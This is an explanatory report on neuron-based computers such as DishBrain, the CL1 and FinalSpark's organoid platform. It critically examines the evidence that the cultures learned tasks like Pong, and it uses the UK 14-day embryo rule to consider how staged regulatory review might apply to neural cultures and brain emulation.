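# Oversight of neuron-based computers and what it predicts for brain emulation

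## What are neuron-based computers, and what is staged review?

A neuron-based computer is a device in which living neurons on an electrode chip exchange signals with software. Researchers have recorded from neurons on such chips since the 1970s, but companies have offered such devices as computing products only in the past few years. Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, built DishBrain, whose neurons improved at a simplified version of the video game Pong. It now sells a successor, the CL1. FinalSpark, another company, gives researchers online access to small clumps of living neural tissue. Organoid intelligence, a research programme led from Johns Hopkins University, aims to make similar clumps learn and compute.

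The tasks are simple so far, but the material interests ethicists and lawyers because the neurons are alive, many are human, and there is no agreed test for when a network of them would begin to have experiences. It is also unclear whose permission a laboratory or company should need before building a larger network. Some people expect computers to simulate whole brains one day. Those simulations would raise much the same problem without living cells, so how institutions have handled living neurons may give some indication of how they will handle simulations.

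### From a blood sample to a closed loop

Early experiments used neurons from embryonic rodents. These cultures usually last for weeks and at best for months, every batch requires killing animals, and rodent cells differ from human ones. Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025), most of them at Cortical Labs, list these drawbacks in *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro* and argue for using human neurons instead. To make these, technicians first reprogram blood or skin cells from an adult donor into induced pluripotent stem cells, which resemble the cells of an early embryo and can turn into almost any tissue.

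Researchers turn stem cells into neurons in two ways. The slower way is to add chemical signals in a sequence that imitates the one an embryo receives. Blocking certain signalling pathways turns the stem cells into neural stem cells, which form rosettes that correspond to the embryo's neural tube. Later signals determine which region of the nervous system the neurons will resemble. This produces a mixture of neurons and supporting cells called glia. The faster way is to make the stem cells overproduce a protein, often NGN2, that directly switches on neuron development. This yields an almost pure population of one cell type, but that purity also makes the culture less like living brain tissue.

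The choice of route changes the timetable. In the DishBrain experiments, which Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) describe in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, mouse neurons fired in synchronised bursts by day 14 in the dish. Human neurons from the slow route did so only at day 73, while human neurons from the NGN2 route were typically active between days 14 and 24. (The word "sentience" in that title has a thin sense, roughly responsiveness to sensory input. In most of the ethical literature it means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, which is a much larger claim.)

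A neuron signals by firing, which means sending a brief electrical pulse along its membrane. A nearby electrode registers the pulse as a small change in voltage, and stimulation through an electrode can make nearby neurons fire. An electrode array is a chip with many electrodes, on which the cells grow. Dense arrays, which have amplifying circuits on the chip itself, can place several electrodes under a single cell and follow a pulse along one fibre, but they produce more data than software can easily process in real time and typically stimulate at fewer points. Sparser arrays pick up only the general activity of the cells around each electrode, but they are easier to run at speed. Kagan and colleagues see no consensus on which kind suits this work better. Flat arrays of either kind touch only the cells that lie on them, which limits their use with thick tissue.

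Software determines what the signals mean. In DishBrain, the choice of electrodes and the rate of stimulation encoded the ball's position, and neural activity in two other regions of the chip moved the paddle up or down.

Experiments with neuron-based computers differ chiefly in whether the neurons' response changes the input they receive next. In an open loop, it does not. In reservoir computing, the most common open-loop method, researchers send a signal into the culture, record the complicated response, and train a simple statistical model to read an answer from it. All the learning happens in the external model, according to Kagan and colleagues. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) qualify this slightly in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, because living networks may rewire themselves under any steady input.

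In a closed loop, what the neurons do changes the signals they receive next. In DishBrain, the neurons received unpredictable stimulation when the paddle missed the ball and a regular pulse when it hit. This feedback lets researchers ask whether the neurons themselves have learned anything. It also matters ethically, because a culture on its own has no senses and nothing to act on, and a closed loop gives it a crude version of both. Patel and colleagues write that calls for ethical scrutiny have become more pressing as researchers connect organoids to such loops.

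The CL1 combines all of this in one unit. Cortical Labs advertises it as a closed-loop machine that needs no external computer and keeps its neurons alive for up to six months. Discover's *Brain Cells on a Computer Chip Offer Advanced Medical Treatments* gives the number of neurons as 800,000.

### Flat cultures and organoids

DishBrain and the CL1 use monolayer cultures, in which the neurons grow as a flat layer in a dish. A neural organoid is a small three-dimensional structure, grown from stem cells, that models part of a developing brain. The two procedures differ only in their later steps. To make organoids, laboratory staff detach the cells from their plate with an enzyme, spin them briefly, and keep them in non-stick dishes on a shaker, where the cells stick to one another and organise themselves. Ishida, Kagan and colleagues (2026) describe this procedure in *Ethics and Regulation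 of Human Brain Organoid Research* and add that organoids grown with current methods never develop past the equivalent of parts of an early prenatal brain.

Some organoids contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain, while a human brain has nearly 90 billion. These figures come from *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, the report of the Asilomar Conference, a meeting of scientists, ethicists and lawyers in California in November 2025. Organoids have no blood supply, so oxygen and nutrients must seep in from outside, which limits organoids' size to a few millimetres. Researchers partly get round this limit by joining organoids that model different brain regions into larger structures called assembloids.

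Ishida and colleagues, a working group of scientists, philosophers and lawyers, place flat sheets of neurons (monolayers) and balls of neurons (organoids) on a spectrum. Some organoids show more complex electrical activity than some monolayers, but researchers can also induce complex activity in a monolayer, and the group suspects that organoids owe part of their notoriety to looking like miniature brains. Brett Kagan, the second author, is the chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, so he has an interest in how the public sees both, but the biology seems sound. If the two kinds of culture differ only by degree, a rule that applies to organoids by name will miss a flat culture of similar size and activity, an implication the group does not stress. The CL1's 800,000 neurons are not far below the organoid range.

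"Synthetic biological intelligence" is Cortical Labs' name for adaptive behaviour produced by neurons joined to a computer. In the DishBrain paper, it referred to the cultures' ability to organise their activity towards a goal when they received feedback on the results of their actions. By 2025, the company's scientists were using it for the engineering effort of combining cells, chips and software. "Organoid intelligence" is the name of the Johns Hopkins-led programme, which works with organoids. Patel and colleagues, who again include Kagan, treat it as a subset of synthetic biological intelligence. Both names imply intelligence that the evidence has not yet established, whereas "neuron-based computer" covers both groups' devices without implying it.

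### Brain emulation

A brain emulation is a computer simulation built from a scan of a particular brain's structure or activity, whether a fly's, a mouse's or a person's, and meant to respond as that brain would. An emulation contains no cells and needs no feeding, and whoever holds the file could copy it, pause it or run it at another speed, so a dish of neurons is a poor model for one in these respects. People who think about the oversight of emulation still look at living-neuron systems because both may produce a mind-like process that fits no existing legal category. A neural culture is human tissue, but it is not a patient, an animal or an embryo, and Ishida and colleagues find the position of organoids in present regulation ambiguous. An emulation would be even harder to classify, since on its face it is software and data.

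### Staged review

Staged review is oversight in which research may continue past set points only after a body that can refuse permission has examined it. Ordinary committee review often falls short of this. University committees examine individual projects, but participants at the Asilomar meeting complained that these committees only react to what researchers submit and cannot follow a whole field. Five questions help show how close a given arrangement comes to staged review.

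1. What triggers review? The trigger is the fact about a project that makes review compulsory. It might be the type of cell, the source of the money or the size of the tissue. A project without the trigger goes ahead unexamined.
2. Who reviews? Close colleagues, a committee of the same institution and an independent public body have different reasons for saying yes.
3. On what evidence? Reviewers may have only the applicant's description, or they may be able to demand tests, inspections and outside opinions.
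4. What can they refuse? Some reviewers can stop a project, while others can withhold money or merely advise.
5. What happens after approval? A culture may be larger, older or more elaborately connected two years after a committee approved it.

The 14-day limit on research with human embryos is a useful test case for these questions, because nearly all of them have definite answers in British law. The Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* traces the limit to an American government report of 1979, the year after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which an egg and sperm meet outside the body. The recommendation never entered American law. In Britain, the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock in July 1982. It published the committee's conclusions as the Department of Health & Social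 Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), usually known as the Warnock report, which made the limit famous. The committee wrote that IVF had led to situations for which there was either "no law at all" or only law designed for other circumstances. People now say something similar about neural cultures.

Six years later Parliament passed the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, which bars anyone from creating, keeping or using an embryo without a licence. The requirement depends on a physical fact, the existence of a live human embryo outside the body. It applies equally to universities, hospitals and companies, regardless of who funds the work or what the embryo can feel. Parliament later amended the Act to let ministers extend the definition of an embryo by regulation as science or medicine develops, but not to anything that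 contains non-human DNA.

The reviewer is a public body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The minister responsible, Norman Fowler, told Parliament on the day the committee's report was published that the committee wanted such a body to be independent and to include many lay members (Hansard, 1984).

The committee expected the licensing body to make sure that no other research material would serve for the project, and to ask where the embryos came from. Some witnesses wanted to tie the time limit on research to pain. They argued that an embryo's treatment does not matter morally until it can feel, so research could continue until the nervous system begins to form, at about 22 or 23 days, or until it begins to function, at an unknown date, less a few days for safety. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists proposed a limit of 17 days, and the British Medical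 Association 14. The committee conceded that biology offered no single stage at which research obviously had to stop, but held that it must name one to calm public anxiety. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) dates the key decision to a meeting of the sixteen members on 9 November 1983. They set the limit just before the appearance of the primitive streak, a structure that forms at about day 15 and marks the start of the embryo's development as an individual.

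The Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule* explains that Warnock preferred a count of days to a stage of development because researchers and inspectors could apply it consistently. Parliament used both. The Act prohibits keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears, and deems the streak to have appeared by the end of day 14, not counting time in storage. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, therefore considers "primitive streak rule" the more accurate name. Counting days works for embryos because they develop on a similar schedule. Neural cultures do so much less reliably. For example, human neurons grown with the two DishBrain recipes became active weeks apart. Organoids do follow human developmental timing, according to the account given at Asilomar, but scientists have no agreed marker of sentience that a number of days could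 represent.

The HFEA decides whether to grant a licence, but it cannot license work past the appearance of the primitive streak or past day 14. Three members of the committee dissented from allowing embryo research at all, and four others objected to creating embryos for the purpose. A hard limit can be set without unanimity, though this one needed a legislature willing to act on a majority view.

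The committee wanted the licensing body to keep monitoring research after approving it, and wanted any unauthorised use of an embryo to be a crime. Changing the 14-day limit is slower, and only Parliament can do it. Researchers are increasingly able to sustain embryos beyond 14 days, and the HFEA has recommended extending the limit to 28 days, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. About 35 years after the Act, an opinion article in PoliticsHome complained that the government had still not formally responded to the regulator's separate 2023 proposals for updating the law.

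## What did the DishBrain experiment do, and what did it show?

DishBrain tested whether a flat layer of neurons would improve at a game when its only feedback was the electrical input that followed each hit or miss. Cortical Labs ran the experiment with Monash University, University College London and other institutions, and Kagan and colleagues reported it in the journal *Neuron* in 2022. Human and mouse cultures kept a ball in play better after five minutes than at the start, while the control set-ups did not improve. The gain was small and apparently did not last between sessions, so whether it counts as learning is debatable.

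### Cells, chip and game

With an animal ethics committee's approval, the team took mouse neurons from the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, of embryos about 15 days old. They placed about 800,000 of these cells on each chip, and the cultures were ready after about ten days. The human cells came from stem cell lines made from the foreskin tissue of newborn donors. The team placed about a million of these on each chip, and they were ready at around day 80. Both figures are for the cells initially placed on a chip and include some glia, so fewer neurons probably took part in the game.

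The chip, from the Swiss company MaxWell Biosystems, has about 26,000 electrodes in eight square millimetres. The software could record from 1,024 of them at once. It assigned 626 of these to a sensory area and divided the rest between two motor regions. Only eight electrodes, all in the sensory area, delivered input.

The game had one paddle and no opponent. The ball moved at a fixed speed and bounced off the walls, and a rally ended when it got past the paddle. Each session lasted 20 minutes and ran as a loop:

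1. The software converted the ball's position into pulses. The choice among the eight electrodes encoded the ball's height relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate encoded its distance, from 4 pulses a second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle.
2. Every 10 milliseconds, the software counted the neurons' firing in the two motor regions. The paddle moved up if one region was more active and down if the other was.
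3. After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same regular burst, 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second, and play continued.
4. After a miss, randomly chosen electrodes delivered pulses at random moments for four seconds, at twice the voltage. Four seconds of silence followed, and then a new ball set off in a random direction.

Few cultures fire evenly across a chip, and a culture that was more active on one side drove the paddle to one edge, which could have spoiled the result. The software therefore scaled each region's activity towards a common target rate. This helped, but the most lopsided cultures still did no better than the controls.

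The other problem was that electrodes pick up the system's own pulses, which the software can wrongly count as neurons firing. In an early pilot the controls seemed to play well, and the team suspected this error. The team's first fix was unreliable, so in the final version the software ignored all motor readings whenever it issued a stimulation command.

### The free energy principle

Game-playing software usually learns by trying to maximise a score. A dish of cortical neurons lacks the brain's motivation pathways, so the team needed another form of reward. They took one from the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, a co-author of the DishBrain paper.

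According to the theory, anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were minimising surprise. "Surprise" has a technical meaning here. If a system's internal model gives an input *o* the probability p(*o*), the surprise of that input is −log p(*o*). Unlikely inputs are therefore very surprising, and near-certain ones are hardly surprising at all. Calculating surprise directly would mean considering every possible cause of the input, so the theory uses a more manageable quantity, the free energy F:

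F = −log p(*o*) + D

D is the distance between the system's current estimate of what is causing its input and the best estimate its model allows. D is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise, and lowering F lowers the upper limit on surprise. A system can lower F by improving its estimate, which shrinks D and corresponds to perception. It can also act so that its inputs become more probable under its model, which shrinks the first term. The version of the theory that includes action is called active inference. The literature on it uses "beliefs" as a mathematical term, which does not imply that a dish of cells has beliefs in the everyday sense.

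Based on the theory, Cortical Labs expects neural systems to organise their activity to make their environment more predictable. If that is right, a regular pulse should act as a reward for a neural culture, and random stimulation as a penalty. Firing patterns that lead to hits should persist, and patterns that lead to misses should break up.

A culture that improves under this scheme is consistent with the theory, but other explanations are possible. The two signals differed in more than predictability, since the random one was stronger, slower and forty times longer. Kagan and colleagues also offer a more conventional explanation, in which the regular burst strengthens connections between neurons and the random one destabilises them. This explanation relies only on the ordinary ways connections change with use.

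### Controls and results

The main experiment had 399 sessions, spread over five conditions.

| Condition | What moved the paddle | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | Firing, with ball signals and feedback | 138, from 11 cultures |
| Mouse neurons | Firing, with ball signals and feedback | 101, from 9 cultures |
| Rest | Firing of live neurons that received no stimulation | 42, from 20 cultures |
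| Liquid only | Readings from a chip without cells | 80, from 6 chips |
| Simulation | Random noise from a computer | 38, from 3 random seeds |

The team compared the first five minutes of each session with the remaining fifteen on three measures. Rally length was the average number of hits before a miss. An ace was a rally in which the paddle missed the first ball. A long rally had more than three hits.

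Only the human and mouse cultures improved their rally length, and in the last fifteen minutes both beat all three controls. They also had fewer aces and more long rallies than in their own first five minutes. Their advantage over the controls was less consistent on these two measures. For example, mouse cultures did not have significantly fewer aces than chips with no cells. The paper is inconsistent about which cultures beat all three controls on long rallies, naming the mouse cultures in its text but the human cultures in a figure legend.

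Human cultures also began badly, with shorter rallies in the first five minutes than the mouse cultures, the chips without cells and the simulation. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the cells were controlling the paddle poorly at first, or perhaps exploring. Either way, part of the human cultures' improvement only brought them up to the level of the chips without cells and the simulation.

The team also checked some simple ways a culture might appear to improve. The simulated paddle moved most of all but did no better than the other controls, which suggests that moving more was not enough to hit more balls. Cultures with more long rallies tended to have fewer aces, whereas a paddle stuck in one corner might produce a few long rallies along with many aces. Kidney cells, which do not fire, showed no improvement either.

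A separate experiment of 486 sessions tested whether the feedback mattered. It also used human neurons made by the faster NGN2 route. The team ran three versions of the game, each for three sessions a day over three days:

- **Stimulus** (27 cultures): the normal game, with a regular burst after a hit and random pulses after a miss.
- **Silent** (17 cultures): no burst after a hit, and a pause without stimulation after a miss. The ball then restarted in a random direction.
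- **No feedback** (15 cultures): the cells still received signals about the ball, but nothing marked a hit or a miss. The ball simply bounced off the wall behind the paddle and carried on.

Only the cultures in the normal game lengthened their rallies significantly over a session, measured against their own resting performance. In the last fifteen minutes they outperformed the other two groups, and the silent group outperformed the group without feedback by a smaller margin. The cultures without feedback were alive and received the same kind of ball signal, so information about the ball was not enough to produce improvement. This is the paper's best evidence that the consequences of the neurons' firing mattered.

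The silent result is harder to fit to the theory, since silence seems a predictable input. Kagan and colleagues reply that the ball still restarted in a random direction, so a miss still led to uncertainty. They also looked for surprise in the neurons' own activity, using information entropy, a measure of disorder. For an electrode group with probability *p* of firing in a tenth of a second, it is

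H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy (H) is zero when firing is certain or impossible, and highest when the chance of firing is 50%. As predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after random stimulation. But it rose even higher after the silent pauses, although the cultures given those pauses improved less. The team calls the findings supportive but not conclusive, which seems right.

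### How large was the gain?

The paper's text gives test statistics for its main comparisons but not how many more balls the neurons hit. The t-value for improvement in rally length was 10.44 for human cultures and 6.15 for mouse cultures. A t-value measures a difference relative to its uncertainty, so a small difference can produce a large t-value if there are enough sessions. The p-value for human cultures was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which matches a test that counts all 138 sessions as independent. But those sessions came from only 11 cultures, and sessions from the same culture probably resemble one another, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The team did not randomise the experiments or hide the conditions from the people running them, although it hid the conditions where possible before the final analysis.

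*Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency in a Simulated Gameworld* (Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues, 2024) gives the averages needed to judge the size of the effect. It compares DishBrain cultures with three algorithms that learn by trial and error, looking at sample efficiency, or how much a learner improves for a given amount of practice. DQN estimates the long-run value of each possible move, while A2C and PPO directly adjust their rule for choosing moves.

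It matched the two sides by number of rallies. An average culture got through about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so each algorithm received 70. The team trained 150 separate networks per algorithm, each from a different random start, and set them against 174 human and 110 mouse sessions. It also varied what the algorithms received:

- a 40 × 40 pixel image of the game;
- four numbers giving the positions of the ball and the paddle;
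- the ball's position alone, in a code close to the one the neurons received.

It tuned the algorithms' settings as well, though it could not search every combination.

These are the results for the image version. Each cell gives the first five minutes and then the last fifteen.

| Player | Hits per rally | Aces (% of rallies) | Long rallies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 0.651 → 0.854 | 54.4 → 49.3 | 4.5 → 10.4 |
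| Mouse neurons | 0.716 → 0.852 | 53.3 → 50.2 | 7.3 → 12.0 |
| DQN | 0.709 → 0.738 | 52.2 → 50.1 | 9.8 → 10.2 |
| A2C | 0.705 → 0.738 | 51.8 → 50.3 | 7.4 → 10.0 |
| PPO | 0.716 → 0.709 | 54.7 → 53.3 | 8.1 → 8.5 |

DQN can stand in for a player that has learned almost nothing, because its hits per rally hardly changed over 70 rallies, although it was not one of the controls in the 2022 experiment. In the last fifteen minutes, human cultures averaged 0.854 hits per rally and DQN averaged 0.738. A session of 69 rallies has about 52 in its last fifteen minutes, so the human cultures would hit about 44 balls in that time, about six more than DQN. They still missed the first ball in about half of their rallies.

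The standardised effect size, Hedges' g, was about 0.2, which is small by convention. The averages were about a fifth of a standard deviation apart, so if the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen human score would beat a randomly chosen DQN score about 56 times in 100. The ratio of the reported t-values to the effect sizes implies that the analysis counted each minute of play as a separate observation, which again makes the difference look more certain than it is.

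### Did the neurons beat the algorithms?

Khajehnejad and colleagues conclude that the cultures learned faster than the algorithms from the same number of rallies. This holds for hits per rally with all three kinds of input to the algorithms, and the cultures improved significantly while the algorithms did not. The advantage is less consistent on the other measures. By the end of the session, human cultures did not do significantly better than DQN with image input on aces or long rallies, though they did have fewer aces than DQN with only position input.

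The human cultures also improved the most in relative terms, by about 31 per cent in hits per rally compared with 4 per cent for DQN. Much of this comes from their low starting point, as they began with about half as many long rallies as DQN and finished level.

Comparing the cultures and algorithms over the same number of rallies also favours the cultures. The three algorithms are known to need a lot of practice, and 70 rallies is very little for a network that starts from random settings. When the team let the algorithms play 11,000 rallies, all three learned the game well. Khajehnejad and colleagues acknowledge that other algorithms are designed to learn from less practice, but leave most of those comparisons for future work.

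They did test one such alternative, an agent based on active inference. A version that could draw on seven past steps matched the human cultures and in some cases outperformed them, while a version with three did not. So software with the right design can equal the neurons at this game after the same amount of practice. The experiment supports the claim that small cultures adapt within a few dozen rallies. It does not show that living neurons have a general advantage over software, and a game in which every player misses the first ball half the time is a weak basis for claiming one.

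Both studies also involved people with a stake in the outcome. The 2022 paper's conflict-of-interest statement, which Byrne reproduces in *Human Brain Cells in a Dish Learn to Play Pong*, names Kagan and Andy Kitchen as shareholders of Cortical Labs with patent interests. Three of the 2024 comparison's authors worked for the company during the research. Both teams made their data public, so outsiders can check the analysis, but a replication by an independent laboratory would be more convincing.

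### Was it learning, and was it Pong?

The 2022 paper describes the cultures' behavior inconsistently. Kagan and colleagues put "learning" in quotation marks in the highlights, refer to "apparent learning" in the abstract, and conclude that the cultures display "intelligent and sentient behavior", using "sentient" in the same thin sense as in the title. The wording also matters outside the laboratory, because a regulator that made learning a trigger for review would need to know whether DishBrain counted.

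The evidence for learning is that the neurons' behaviour changed with experience, in the direction the feedback favoured, and only when there was feedback. During play, firing in the sensory area was also more closely correlated with firing in the motor regions than at rest, and the two motor regions more often fired separately, which steering requires. Some of these changes were slight. The correlation between the motor regions fell over the first five minutes, but time explained only about 1.3 per cent of its variation.

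Learning usually also implies a lasting change. Kagan and colleagues did not find robust improvement from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start afresh in each session. They point out that cortical cells are not specialised for long-term memory, which may explain the result. But stimulation could also have put the network into a temporary state that happened to suit the game. On a graph of rally length, a few minutes of altered excitability would look much like learning.

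A more serious gap is the lack of a control that separates the effect of feedback from the effect of the bursts themselves. Cultures in the normal game received random bursts after every miss, while the cultures without feedback never received them. The bursts might have improved play by disturbing the network, whether or not they followed a miss. To rule this out, researchers could record the bursts one culture receives during the normal game and give a second culture the same bursts at the same moments, regardless of how it was playing. If only the first culture improved, the link between action and consequence would explain the improvement. The silent condition helps a little, because its cultures played better than those without feedback despite receiving no bursts, but they did not improve significantly over time.

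Whether the neurons were playing Pong depends partly on how we describe the experiment. The cells received pulses on eight electrodes, and the software translated firing in two regions into paddle movements. The same pulses and regions could have stood for a thermostat or a steering wheel. This alone doesn't rule out that the cultures played, since any player, including a person, receives a game through some code. But it does mean that "Pong" describes the software better than it describes the cells. Nothing in the results suggests that a culture represented a ball, a paddle or a game, and the result would be just as interesting without the Pong display.

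The result is most fairly described as short-term adaptation, a term that doesn't imply memory or understanding. Within minutes, the neurons adjusted their firing in a way that depended at least partly on what followed it. Kagan and colleagues proposed some of the experiments that could justify a stronger term, including decoupling stimulation from the game, lengthening the delay between firing and its effect, and testing other types of neuron that might retain their gains.

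## How did these systems move from the laboratory to the market?

Researchers connected living neurons to machines long before anyone sold such systems. Steve Potter's laboratory at Georgia Tech began building robots controlled by cultured rat neurons around 1999. In 2004 Thomas DeMarse at the University of Florida trained 25,000 rat neurons to fly a simulated F-22 fighter, as Buntz (2026) recounts in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*. Anyone attempting similar work needed a laboratory that could grow the cells. Since 2023, companies have offered remote access to neurons they keep alive, so a customer needs only an internet connection and some code.

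### From remote access to a boxed machine

The Swiss company FinalSpark was first to market. Its founders, Fred Jordan and Martin Kutter, had hoped to build a thinking machine from artificial neural networks, but turned to real neurons because the artificial networks progressed slowly and used a lot of electricity. By 2023, outside researchers could run experiments on the company's organoids through a service called the Neuroplatform, according to Spichak (2026), in *Biocomputing*. Each organoid is connected to eight electrodes. Customers write Python programs that stimulate the tissue and record its response, and they can also expose it to dopamine and serotonin, two of the brain's chemical messengers, as a training signal. FinalSpark gave nine universities free access. National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* gives the price for others as $1,000 a month.

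Cortical Labs launched the CL1 on 2 March 2025 at about $35,000. According to an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *World-First Biocomputing Platform Hits the Market*, the first 115 units were due to ship that summer, and units bought in a rack of 30 would cost $20,000 each. The article also lists remote use of one unit at $300 a week.

Inside the CL1, neurons grow across a silicon chip in a nutrient solution. Pumps circulate the fluid, filters remove waste, and other parts mix gases and control the temperature. Kagan called the unit "a body in a box". It also holds the electronics that stimulate and record the cells, and an operating system, biOS, that can run a simulated world for them. The neurons live for six months at most. When they die, the owner needs a new culture, and anything the old one learned is lost.

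The CL1's chip has far fewer electrodes than DishBrain's. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026), a study that used the cloud service, reports 64, of which 60 are available to users, whereas the DishBrain software could record from 1,024 at once. The CL1 makes up for this by delivering input through up to 59 electrodes instead of eight, with a delay of under a millisecond instead of five, according to HotHardware's *Cortical Labs Ships $35K Bio-Computer With Human Brain Cells For AI Research*. But if a culture has 800,000 neurons, there is one usable electrode for about every 13,000, so users, and anyone who wanted to monitor the culture for its own sake, would get only a coarse sample of its activity.

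Spichak describes three ways to use a CL1. Customers can buy the hardware, grow their own cells and write their own software. They can rent time on Cortical Labs' units through the Cortical Cloud, which the company advertises as needing "no lab or device". Or they can commission an experiment and have the company run all of it. The choice affects who might review the work. A university that buys a CL1 has human stem cells on its premises and probably a committee that deals with them. When a programmer rents one, only the company selling the service handles the tissue.

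### From a video game to a server rack

In late February 2026, Cortical Labs posted a video of human neurons on a CL1 playing *Doom*, a 1993 shooting game. The project came out of a hackathon the company organised with Stanford University. Sean Cole wrote the code. Most accounts call him an independent researcher, but Spichak calls him a graduate student. Kagan described the result as an example of what people with little experience can build in seven to ten days.

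The company announced its first data centres within weeks. One, in Melbourne, would have 120 units, according to Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The other would be in Singapore, with the data centre operator DayOne and the medical school of the National University of Singapore (NUS). DayOne described a rack of 20 units at the university and a later move into one of its own commercial buildings. It said the site could eventually reach 1,000 units, subject to technical tests and regulatory approval.

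The partners showed the 20-unit rack to about 80 guests on 6 August 2026. NUS Medicine (2026) calls it the first independently operated rack of its kind and says that Rickie Patani, a professor of neuroscience at the university, supervises the cell culture. Hon Weng Chong, the founder and chief executive of Cortical Labs, said that the prototype "shifts the conversation from research to commercial application", and named drug discovery, robotics, cybersecurity and fraud detection as possible uses. None of these is yet a working product. Karl Friston, a co-author of the DishBrain paper, thinks the CL1 is useful mainly for letting scientists experiment on "a little synthetic brain" rather than for computing.

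The number of neurons in the rack is uncertain. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports 16 million, or 800,000 in each of its 20 units. Tom's Hardware gives 200,000 per unit, or 4 million in total. Neither the university's announcement nor Cortical Labs' product page gives a number. TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers* suggests that the larger figure comes from earlier coverage of DishBrain. That seems unlikely, because the 2026 study of encoding strategies also reports about 800,000 neurons in each CL1 culture.

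Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* offers the most likely explanation. It reports that a unit can house about 800,000 neurons and that 200,000 played *Doom*. Reporters may have mistaken the 200,000 in the video for the machine's standard number. If so, the Singapore rack would hold 16 million neurons with its units filled to the usual level, but nobody has confirmed that they are.

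IO+ compares the rack's 16 million neurons with the number in a frog's brain, which is misleading because the rack holds 20 separate cultures and a frog's neurons form one connected network. If regulators ever use neuron numbers to trigger review, they would have to specify whether to count the neurons in each culture or in a whole building. The university's announcement could also confuse a regulator applying a rule for organoids, because it refers to "brain-like organoids" although the CL1 uses flat cultures.

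### What did the neurons do, and what did the software do?

Software can do some of the learning at three points in a neuron-based computer. An encoder turns information about the task into electrical pulses, a decoder turns the neurons' firing into an answer or a move, and a training program decides what feedback the cells receive. If any of these improves with practice, the whole system can improve even if the neurons do not. The DishBrain team fixed the rules for all three in advance, apart from a scaling step that evened out activity across the chip, but later systems gave software a larger role.

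Feng Guo of Indiana University Bloomington and his colleagues introduced Brainoware in *Nature Electronics* in 2023. It uses a brain organoid for reservoir computing. Patel and colleagues describe its task as recognising patterns that unfold over time, such as speech, with very little training data. They attribute this to the organoid's ability to rewire itself.

The software's contribution is easy to identify here, because the external statistical model learns which response goes with which answer. The organoid turns the signal into a richer one that is easier to classify, and may get better at this as its connections change. The small amount of training data is weaker evidence of the organoid's contribution than it seems, because reservoir computing uses labelled examples only to train a small model, and so needs few of them even when the reservoir is an electronic circuit. Training the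 same model on the original signal would help to isolate the organoid's contribution, as would using an organoid whose connections a drug had prevented from changing.

**FinalSpark.** The Neuroplatform is a service for experiments and has no headline result comparable to *Pong* or *Doom*. Some users study how stimulation changes the connections in an organoid. The company has also connected the platform to a large language model that designs and runs experiments. Jordan says these experiments were similar in quality to what researchers would have achieved with the same tools, but this is a result about the language model rather than the organoids. He considers training the tissue the field's biggest unsolved problem, which suggests that FinalSpark does not yet claim to have organoids that reliably learn tasks.

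A team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, tested whether peppercorn-sized organoids grown from mouse cells could learn to keep a pole upright on a virtual cart by moving the cart left or right (Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, *Cell Reports*, February 2026). Organoids that received training signals at random succeeded 4.5 per cent of the time, while those whose training adapted to their performance succeeded 46 per cent of the time, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026).

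This is better evidence of learning in the tissue than the *Doom* video. Both groups received training stimulation, a control that DishBrain lacked, so stimulation alone does not explain the gap. However, a program chose the training signals based on the organoid's performance, so some of the 46 per cent is due to the program finding stimulation that happened to produce the right response. Like the DishBrain cultures, the organoids lost the skill fairly soon, as Science News' *Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game* reports.

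**Doom.** Software had the largest role here. Cole, in *doom-neuron*, the public code for the project, describes a loop that works roughly as follows:

1. An encoder, which is itself an artificial neural network, takes in the game screen and the distances to nearby walls. It chooses which electrodes to stimulate, how strongly and how often.
2. The CL1 delivers the pulses and counts how often the neurons fire.
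3. A decoder turns the counts into moves. In the version in the video, each move depended on a weighted sum of the counts.
4. The neurons receive feedback that depends on the reward the player has earned in the game, and the program can make it stronger when the outcome is unexpected.
5. PPO, one of the three algorithms from the DishBrain comparison, adjusts the encoder so that it chooses pulses that lead to higher rewards. By default it can adjust the decoder too.

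In *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, Buntz (2026) quotes a comment in the code that the CL1 "performs NO computation". The comment means that the box only delivers pulses and returns counts, while the game and the learning software run on another machine. Alon Loeffler, who presented the Doom video for Cortical Labs, said that the neurons played "a lot like a beginner" and died often.

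Cole anticipated the objection that the software was doing all the learning. He replied that the system learned nothing when he replaced the neurons' firing with random numbers or zeros, and that the rewards still went up when he froze the encoder during testing.

The first reply doesn't show that the neurons did more than relay information. The decoder receives information about the game only through their firing, so cutting off the firing would stop the learning either way. The second reply is more relevant, because something other than the encoder must have changed. But the decoder could also learn under the default settings, and Cole does not say whether he froze it as well or how much the rewards rose.

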